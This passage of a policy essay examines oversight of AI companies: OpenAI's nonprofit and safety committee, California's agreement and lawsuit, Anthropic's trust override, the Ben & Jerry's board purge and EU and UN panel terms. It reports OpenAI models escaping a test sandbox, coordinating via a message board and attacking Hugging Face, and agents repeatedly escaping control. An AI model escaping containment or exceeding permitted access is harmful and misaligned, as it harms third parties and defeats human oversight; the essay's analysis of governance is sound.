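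The agreement also wouldn't have protected the directors who lost their seats in 2023. The attorneys general secured the nonprofit's power over the company but gave much less protection to its directors. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's rights over the PBC or a move out of the state. It doesn't have to give this notice when the nonprofit's directors leave.

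OpenAI's agreement shows that officials can write binding rules for a private oversight body. An agreement could go further by fixing the length of terms and letting a state official block an improper dismissal. OpenAI's does neither, so it doesn't properly test the case for public supervision.

### The record since the restructuring

The clearest evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described many other times when the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and this had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

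This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, but it is hard to judge how much it proves because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that management could easily accept.

The testimony weakens a criticism from the time of the restructuring. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was already a counterexample, although it lasted only five days. The two formal delays were less dramatic, but the testimony doesn't show that anyone reversed them.

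The hardest test came two months after Kolter testified. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Some of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In its review that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) pieced together the warnings that came before:

- Agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) began communicating through an improvised message board on 12 May.
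- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not have to stop.
- The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

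The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. If nobody did, its members had no chance to act on them. Otherwise, the members either failed to see the danger or asked for measures that didn't work. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident, so the committee may end up reviewing its own role.

The attack also shows the limits of a power to halt releases, because these models did harm before OpenAI had released them. The committee's mandate includes how OpenAI develops models, and its approval right could cover dangerous tests. But a committee that mainly reviews models shortly before launch would see such a problem too late.

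Part of the difficulty may be a lack of staff. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, largely for grantmaking and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he sees the division of labour that way, the nonprofit is unlikely to build a strong oversight staff on its own.

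*OpenAI Report Card* claims that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the SSC properly. The text is less specific, requiring the PBC to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. This right is strong on paper, but the nonprofit's board has to ask for the help, and most of its members also sit on the PBC's board, which would have to provide it.

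The coalition went through the 20 commitments one by one. Its verdicts, from early September 2026, were as follows.

| Verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's chair can observe the PBC's board meetings |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The PBC supports the nonprofit with staff and resources |
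| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | The PBC publishes an annual report on its mission |

The coalition opposed the restructuring, so OpenAI would doubtless grade itself higher. Still, eight of the commitments received only a presumed pass, meaning that outsiders saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI was complying. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings with the company.

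One of the three potential failures concerns the promise that most of the PBC's directors will be independent. The PBC's own board decides which directors count as independent. The coalition doubted the board's standards, partly because the two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI has said little about the nonprofit's independence. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not respond when asked how it would safeguard that independence. The first annual report, due around the end of October 2026, would be a natural place to answer. OpenAI had not published it by early September 2026. The coalition wanted it to cover the SSC's role before the attack, the committee's staff and money, and how directors handle their duties to two boards. But the agreement only requires a public report on progress towards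 the mission, so OpenAI could comply without covering any of this.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't in itself end the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, because selling ordinary shares to the public doesn't affect the Class N stock. The nonprofit would generally have to approve any new stock with a vote on directors. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right to appoint directors and the SSC's contract will both survive.

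Under the agreement, however, the nonprofit's board could decide to give up the Class N stock. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since this would amount to a change of control. The attorney general would then have time to sue, but the agreement gives the state no veto.

A listing could also make it easier for investors to remove directors. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company in October 2025. If votes follow ownership, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined votes to reach two-thirds without it. The coalition estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the nonprofit's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the share of votes needed to about 86%. Selling new shares in a listing would reduce both figures further, though investors would still be far from controlling the board.

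The nonprofit has its own financial reason to want fast growth. Under the restructuring, it receives additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement raised the concern that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. The members wouldn't receive the money themselves, but they sit on the board of a charity that would have much more to give away.

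### Whether officials can and will enforce the rules

The main objection to public supervision is that the officials who negotiate a settlement may be unable or unwilling to enforce it. The officials who negotiated with OpenAI were in their strongest position before October 2025, while the company still wanted their assurance that they would not object to its restructuring. To enforce the agreement now, they have to persuade a judge that OpenAI has broken a promise, and some of the promises are vague. The agreement sends disputes to a court in San Francisco but sets no penalties.

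Officials also need to know what is happening inside the company. The agreement entitles Bonta's office to meet senior PBC staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The office can hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. If it wants an expert opinion on whether the SSC should have stopped a dangerous test, it has to find the money elsewhere. Like the committee, the office therefore relies heavily on the company's account of its own models.

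California's stake in the industry will raise doubts about the officials' willingness to act. The first commitment in the agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. California Attorney General Bonta listed this alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets when he announced the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The commitment does not make an overseer more independent, and it gives the state another reason to keep the company happy.

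The sums have grown since. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that counted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's multi-billion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Stigler would have expected this to influence officials. An attorney general could hesitate to threaten a company that helps pay for the state's schools, even without a bribe or a job offer.

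Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the PBC and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

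OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet examined either side's account.

The lawsuit is good evidence that California's economic interest doesn't rule out enforcement, but it raises doubts about the state's access to information. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. He also writes that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. If he is right, the state could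 not get complete information even with subpoenas and a standing right to regular meetings.

The lawsuit also doesn't show that California would act to keep an overseer in office. The laws cited at the head of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and Bonta could use them against a developer that had never had a nonprofit or a safety committee. Suing the nonprofit puts pressure on its directors to supervise the company better, but it doesn't protect a director who already supervises it well from colleagues who want a quieter replacement.

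Future officials may also care less about supervision. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so a company's supervisor can change with an election. OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end the California agreement, but the text doesn't require a judge's approval. A later attorney general who was friendlier to the company could therefore agree to end the protections.

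Even a determined official can't act on a problem without knowing about it. Hugging Face made the July attack public and reported it to the police. But if the nonprofit's board quietly dropped an SSC member after an unwelcome vote, there might be no outside victim to report it, and the agreement wouldn't require anyone to tell the attorney general.

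## The case for overseers whom investors can dismiss

Supporters of a self-perpetuating trust or a state-supervised nonprofit mostly worry that overseers will give in to investors. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry as much about overseers who refuse to give in when they should (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). They argue that overseers whom investors can't dismiss may cost investors a great deal and still set back the overseers' own cause. On this view, Anthropic's override is a safeguard.

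### Why overseers might do too much

Fried and Reiter study self-perpetuating overseers who can overrule a company's investors to serve a public mission, and call them guardians. They know of only three companies where guardians have had a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians have little besides their own judgement to constrain them. A company can measure profit and reward directors for it, but a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to reward in the same way. Investors without an override can't replace the guardians either. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, because the company keeps needing investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but say that guardians with so few constraints can also do too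 much.

They don't count investor losses alone as a failure, since guardians exist to give up some profit. They think the arrangement clearly fails when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what the guardians wanted, an outcome they call "double trouble".

An override should make this less likely. In the Fortune article *Harvard Law*, Gioino (2026) reports Fried's explanation that guardians don't want to lose their seats, so they will back off if investors strongly object to a plan. In Fried's view, they can still push the company partway in their direction.

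Fried and Reiter admit that guardians whom investors can dismiss have less power to protect the public and are more likely to do too little. They do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's investors had an override. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not say which dispute it was or which side hired him.

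### A board that Unilever couldn't dismiss

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined business with progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. To buy the company, the consumer goods group Unilever agreed in 2000 to leave Ben & Jerry's social mission to an independent board.

Unilever filled two of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected each other and the chair by majority vote. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing on the directors' side, Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the remaining ones requested it in writing. The filing quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on how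 long the board would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive.

For about two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the board objected to closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever gave way, according to the board.

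The open conflict began in July 2021, when the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. On 19 July Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, expire at the end of 2022. Israeli law barred sellers from boycotting the territories while selling in the rest of the country, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel too. The chief executive nevertheless added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that promise.

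At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, a licensee with eighteen months left on his contract when the boycott was announced, sued. Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. This episode is Fried and Reiter's main example of double trouble.

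The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees opposed (Fortune, 2022). Unilever settled that December, agreeing to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised at least $20 million over ten years for Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking Mittal's donations and censoring statements on Gaza. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected the first groups she chose.

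By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The new Magnum Ice Cream Company became Ben & Jerry's parent in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever spun off the brands at least partly to protect itself from the board.

### The nine-year limit

On 15 December 2025, about a week after the spin-off, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year term limit for directors that counted years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007 and become chair in 2018 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), had to leave immediately. Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson had to leave at the end of the year, according to FoodNavigator's *Ben and Jerry’s removes three board members following introduction of new rules* (2025).

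Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. Fried and Reiter write that the three remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, but the directors claim in their court filing that all of them were unlawfully removed. By January 2026, the chief executive and a director whom Unilever had appointed were the only two of eight members left.

Magnum said the changes matched the merger agreement, its own policies and standard governance codes, according to The Shelby Report (2025). It argues that the directors became "ineligible" to serve and that this differs from removal, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, which relays the trade publication Dairy Reporter. The directors reply that the 2000 agreement forbids removing them without a majority request and that nobody made one.

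Magnum gave a second reason in Mittal's case. HNGN's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026) reports that Magnum accused her of serious misconduct and cited an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the company funded. The audit raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Mittal called the changes a "midnight purge" and complained that Magnum was hiding the audit report.

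On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Wells-Spackman reported in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026) that some claims about corporate control and money survived. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen says the appointments were improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement.

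On 4 September Magnum filed its defence to the charge of wrongful removal and counterclaims against Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), so the legality of the removals was still in dispute that month.

### A term limit that works as a dismissal

Whatever the court decides, the limit had the effect of a dismissal. Magnum needed the independent directors' consent to remove Mittal, but it got her out by changing the rules on who could serve. Because the limit counted past service, Magnum could tell in advance who would have to leave under a limit of any given length. Mittal could have stayed under a twenty-year limit, or until 2034 under a nine-year limit that started in December 2025. A company that sets both the length of the limit and its starting date can choose which of its overseers to remove.

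Nine years isn't an unreasonable limit in itself. If the 2000 agreement had included it, Mittal would have left in 2016, two years before she became chair. The independent directors' seats also came close to failing the asset test. As a group, the directors could re-elect each other indefinitely, choose every successor and block any removal.

It is disputed whether a director could profit from the seat. Magnum alleges that Mittal brought friends onto the board ahead of independent candidates and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer says that Magnum is trying to assassinate her character because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights. If the allegations are true, Magnum had good reason to want her removed. But Magnum was also the company she was supposed to check, and its new rules caused the board to lose every independent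 director, not just the one it accused of misconduct.

The departures also gave Magnum a say in the succession. Under the 2000 rules, the independent directors chose their own successors, but none remained to do so. If the new appointments stand, the three people Ben & Jerry's named in August can elect the next independent directors. A self-perpetuating body is especially vulnerable to this, because an owner who empties it once can influence its membership for years.

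The same method could work on an AI safety committee. If OpenAI's nonprofit adopted a two-year limit for its Safety and Security Committee and counted past service, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair since September 2024, would lose his seat at once. The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, could describe the change as good governance.

### How much three companies can prove

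Fried and Reiter's case rests on three companies, two that had breakdowns and one whose override nobody has tested. They leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the missions of their controlling foundation and trust fit well with profit, and Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors. These exclusions are sensible but leave little to compare the three companies with. Ordinary boards also make ruinous decisions, and three cases are too few to tell whether guardians do so more often. Fried himself told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

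The evidence on investors' losses is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter write that a fall in Unilever's share price wiped out almost $10 billion around the time of the boycott announcement, but they acknowledge that Unilever also released disappointing results then. For the size of the fall, they cite a Business Insider article of 22 July 2021, whose headline attributes a 6% drop to rising commodity prices and their effect on profit margins. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so that drop amounts to about $9 billion and could account for nearly the whole loss.

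Gioino gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But the longer period leaves even more time for other causes, including a failed bid for part of the drugmaker GSK. A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies between the boycott announcement and the results three days later.

The states' sales are easier to link to the boycott, because the states sold because of their anti-boycott laws. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value. The board caused Unilever lawsuits and political attacks as well as these sales, but it may not have cost investors billions.

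The harm to the board's own mission is much better documented, since Zinger got permanent rights. But the directors failed because Unilever could sell those rights without their consent, and giving the owner more power would hardly have helped them stop ice cream sales in the territories. OpenAI's directors likewise failed in 2023 because the staff could leave, and an override would only have added another way to defeat them.

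Fried and Reiter have a possible reply in a footnote, which suggests that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. A clear override might have shown them those limits in advance and led them to negotiate a smaller change. This is plausible, but it works only if everyone knows the terms of the override, and Anthropic has not published the full details of its own.

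The history of Ben & Jerry's also shows that overseers can bargain without facing the threat of dismissal. Its directors did so for twenty years before the boycott, and again in the 2022 settlement. Fried and Reiter count the payments in that settlement as money the directors extracted through their power to hold up the business. In their filing, the directors present the settlement as a recognition of their authority.

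### Does an override leave any influence?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog ailabwatch, raised the opposite concern in 2024, when Anthropic had not said how large a majority an override needed. He argued that the public information didn't rule out that the Trust would lose its powers as soon as it did anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might never need to use the override, because the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. He didn't claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and accepted that someone might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

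Fried in effect answers that the threat of an override limits the trustees' influence without ending it. He and Stein-Perlman agree that trustees will think about the override before they act. They disagree about how much freedom that leaves the trustees, which depends largely on how much an override would hurt the stockholders.

Suppose that an override would cost stockholders $5 billion, because researchers would resign and customers would lose trust in the company, and that each week of delay to a new model costs them $1 billion. Stockholders who care only about money would tolerate a delay of up to five weeks, since an override would cost them more. Trustees who want four weeks of extra testing would therefore get them, as Fried expects. But if an override cost only $500 million, the trustees could delay the model by just half a week, and Stein-Perlman would be nearly right.

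Trustees who believed a model needed six months of work would lose in both cases, unless they could persuade stockholders that a disaster would cost more than the delay. This is a serious weakness, because Anthropic expected the Trust to focus on extreme events, which may call for the longest delays. If stockholders can override them, the trustees could be left able to insist only on cheap precautions.

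Ben & Jerry's offers some evidence that removing overseers can hurt a company. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohen has threatened to extend a boycott to all of Magnum's brands. The investment firm NorthStar has complained that the company dismantled the social mission, which NorthStar regards as the source of the brand's value. Still, the prospect of a fight with the founders didn't stop Magnum from changing the rules.

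Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's listing. If the founders' 50.1% now lets them block any override, the trustees' freedom to act depends mainly on how much the founders would lose from an override.

An unused override supports neither side, since both Fried and Stein-Perlman would expect trustees to avoid provoking one. The most useful evidence would be a dispute in which the trustees or their directors insisted on a costly precaution, stockholders with enough votes for an override objected, and the trustees kept both the precaution and their powers, which would favour Fried. If trustees instead dropped every proposal that such stockholders opposed, even the inexpensive ones, Stein-Perlman's fear would look justified. Outsiders would need to know both what the trustees first asked for and what the company finally did, and Anthropic has so far published no such record.

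## The case for fixed terms and rotation written into law or charter

Magnum could use a nine-year limit to push out the chair of Ben & Jerry's board because it wrote the limit already knowing who would have to leave. Supporters of fixed terms want a law or charter to set when each term ends before anyone knows who will hold the seat, so that nobody can pick the date to get rid of a particular person. Colleagues, officials and investors then have less say over when an overseer leaves.

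### Why set the date in advance

A known end date makes it easier for an overseer to treat the seat as temporary. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites a report that members of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. An overseer who could lose such an income at any moment has a reason to be careful about whom they annoy. If they know instead that it will stop in three years, they can keep another career going and vote as they think best in the meantime.

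Fixed terms also limit the damage from a bad appointment. An expert who never reads the briefings does much less harm in a two-year term than in a seat with no end date. Even a short term can't prevent a dispute that starts as soon as members are named. Google shut down an external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following internal petitions against two of its members. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a poor choice of first members can threaten a whole board's survival.

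If a seat has no end date, a weak overseer stays until someone makes the effort to remove them. With a fixed term, someone must decide to reappoint them, and outsiders can criticise that decision. The European Commission's regulation on the EU's scientific panel requires the panel's secretariat to publish each expert's CV and declaration of interests, along with most of the panel's opinions. A journalist could review this record before the Commission grants a second term.

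AI also changes quickly enough that board members' expertise can become outdated. Anyone who joined a board nine years ago joined about five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on incidents in which models escaped control and on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better ones), according to the European Commission. A body with regular vacancies can recruit people who currently work on such problems. Still, a member's appointment date is only a rough guide to their knowledge, because members can keep learning in office and a newcomer's knowledge may already be out of date.

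The best-known threshold for overly long board service is nine years, from the UK Corporate Governance Code for ordinary companies. The Code lists service beyond nine years among the circumstances that may impair a director's independence, but a company can still treat such a director as independent if it explains why. Magnum used the same threshold for Ben & Jerry's but required directors who had exceeded it to leave. For an AI safety board, nine years may be a reasonable limit for preventing loyalty to old colleagues from compromising members' independence, but far too long for keeping the board's technical knowledge current.

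### Four sets of rules

The table compares two EU bodies, one UN body and Meta's board, which the company funds. The EU's scientific panel consists of independent experts, while its advisory forum brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN column is based on the panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and the Meta column is based on a 2023 description by Schuett and colleagues.

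| Rule | EU scientific panel | EU advisory forum | UN scientific panel | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Up to 60, all filled | 174 | 40 | 22 |
| Who appoints | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission, from recognised stakeholders | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Trustees appointed by Meta, after a board committee selects candidates |
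| Term | Two years | Two years | Three years | Three years |
| Renewal | Yes, with no cap | Once | No rule | Twice |
| Longest service | No limit | Four years | Unclear | Nine years |
| Removal | For breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality | No rule in the AI Act's article on the forum | No rule | A board committee can recommend it |
| Conflicts of interest | No compromising job or contract with an AI provider; published declarations | A balance of commercial and non-commercial members | Members must disclose conflicts | Background check; Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance |

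Only the forum and Meta's board have a term limit. The forum's limit is less clear in the law than in the table. According to the text of the AI Act on the European Commission's website, the two-year term "may be extended by up to no more than four years", which could mean six years in total. The Commission treats this as a single renewal in its description of the forum.

It's odd that the EU caps service on its advisory forum on AI, which companies can join, but not on its scientific panel, which can issue formal warnings about models, though the regulation limits the panel's chair and vice-chair to one renewal in those posts. The drafters may have worried about running out of experts. They wanted at least one qualified national from each EU country and from the EU's close partners Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and a small country might struggle to find a new one every few years.

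Meta's Oversight Board has a nine-year term limit and a large say over its own membership. One of its committees selects new members and recommends whether to renew existing ones. Schuett and colleagues favour letting a board choose its later members, because the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. A term limit doesn't determine who should make the appointments, so Anthropic's trustees could adopt the same nine-year cap and continue to elect their successors.

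Schuett and colleagues also want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, and say members should never be removed as punishment for a decision on substance. Experts on the EU panel can't lose their seats for an unwelcome opinion alone, but removing them doesn't require a special majority. The AI Office, which is the main recipient of the panel's warnings, may dismiss an expert who breaks the independence rules.

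### Where the rule is written

Fixed terms protect overseers only if the people they might annoy can't easily change those terms. The forum's term is set in the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the EU's member governments would have to amend together. The panel's term is set in a regulation that the Commission adopted after consulting a committee and could presumably change in the same way. The body that appoints the experts therefore also has a good deal of control over how long they serve.

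Company bodies are usually less secure. Schuett and colleagues point out that senior management or the board of directors can disband an internal ethics board at will. A member with a three-year contract could therefore lose the seat after three months. Schuett and colleagues regard external boards as more independent, and a contract can make those boards' decisions binding on the company. They doubt that many companies would agree to this, because it would reduce the company's own power.

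The UN panel has a similar weakness. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027. Governments that disliked its first reports could try to change its mandate or abolish the panel more than a year before any member's term expires.

### Who sits on the EU panel

Most of the EU panel's 60 experts work in academia, and the rest come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, though the formal appointment is up to the Commission. The regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48, for nationals of the EU and its three partner countries, who currently hold 49. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States.

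None of the 60 may have a compromising job or contract with an AI provider, but the Commission applied looser standards to another AI post. It appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the industrial group Siemens, as its first special representative for AI, with a mandate until the end of the following March. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that Siemens had its own strong interests in AI and had lobbied to exempt industry from the stricter parts of the AI Act, according to Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU*. A Commission spokesperson said that precautions would prevent a conflict of interest but declined to describe them, citing data protection.

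Snabe's appointment was shorter than any term in the table, but that did little to satisfy his critics. A short term limits how long a conflict of interest can last, but it doesn't help much if the important advice comes in the first few months.

### The dispute over the UN panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel in an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. At their first meeting, the members elected as co-chairs the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel.

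The General Assembly appointed the panel in a public vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records a result of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

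The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against just one of them. This weakens the argument that fixed terms make reappointment a public decision. If governments vote on a single list again in 2029, they will have to choose between accepting a member they distrust and rejecting 39 others as well.

A separate dispute concerned the members' employers. Guterres had told reporters that everyone would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript. Yet four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report on the nominations, mentions Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

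The UN panel's founding resolution excludes employees of the UN system but not those of AI companies, and it permits up to two members with the same affiliation. Under the EU's rules, the four members who work for AI companies would probably have to choose between their jobs and their seats. The UN's approach has some merit, since company researchers may know things about advanced models that academics don't, and four members can't outvote the other 36. But outsiders then need some way to check how the panel handles these members' interests.

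In July 2026, there was very little public information about the interests of members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report. Members must disclose conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but the UN resolution on the panel doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. The report did name the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but it didn't give the amounts or conditions of their funding.

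Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so nobody can link one government's money to a particular piece of work. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism comes from someone who wanted such a panel.

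The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A connection to a company's donor is more remote than a job at the company, but it is also harder for outsiders to discover, which strengthens the case for publishing the declarations.

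The Council on Foreign Relations' account helps explain why the UN's rules are so thin. In it, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that these countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel's administration and the nomination of experts. Richer countries, he writes, strongly opposed any channel for such influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that gives members a fixed term but leaves open whether they can serve another.

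### When all the seats expire together

The 60 EU experts all serve the same term, which ends in mid-2028. Anyone who replaces one of them serves only the rest of that term, so the Commission could change the entire panel at once.

Replacing all the members of the AI Act scientific panel at once would waste experience. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then almost a quarter of its two-year term had passed. New members also need time to learn the procedures and each other's strengths, and if few current members return in 2028, hardly anyone will be there to teach them.

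The bigger danger is to the panel's independence. A formal alert needs at least 31 of the 60 votes, so 30 experts can block one by withholding their votes. A Commission that wanted fewer alerts could appoint those 30 in a single round. If experts instead served six-year terms and ten seats came up each year, filling 30 seats would take three rounds spread over two years. Journalists and members of parliament might notice the pattern in that time.

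The longer terms that come with staggering lose some of the advantages of short ones. A careless expert could stay for six years, and knowledge that was current at the start might be badly out of date by the end. The EU could reduce the second problem by bringing in temporary specialists for new topics, but it would still have to accept slower rotation to get a panel that nobody can replace all at once.

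### The hold that renewal gives

The main objection to short renewable terms is that the body that decides on renewals can influence members by rewarding cooperative ones and dropping difficult ones. An EU expert who wants to serve for eight years needs one appointment and three renewals from the Commission. A member of Meta's board who wants to serve the full nine years needs two renewals.

The Commission has other ways to put pressure on its experts. It decides, in consultation with the chair, who leads and contributes to the panel's tasks. Experts receive pay for these roles only if the AI Office requested the work, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative can claim expenses but no fee. The Commission also sets the panel's size for each term, after consulting a board of member states, so an expert could lose a seat without being replaced.

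Discretion over renewal matters most when the Commission would prefer an expert to stay silent. Suppose that in the twentieth month of the term an expert organises an alert about a popular model that the AI Office had considered safe. The alert embarrasses the office and annoys a developer that is about to build a data centre in Europe. The Commission can't dismiss the expert for this, but four months later it can decline to renew the expert's term, and the regulation doesn't require it to give a reason. If it replaces 20 other experts at the same time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the alert affected the decision.

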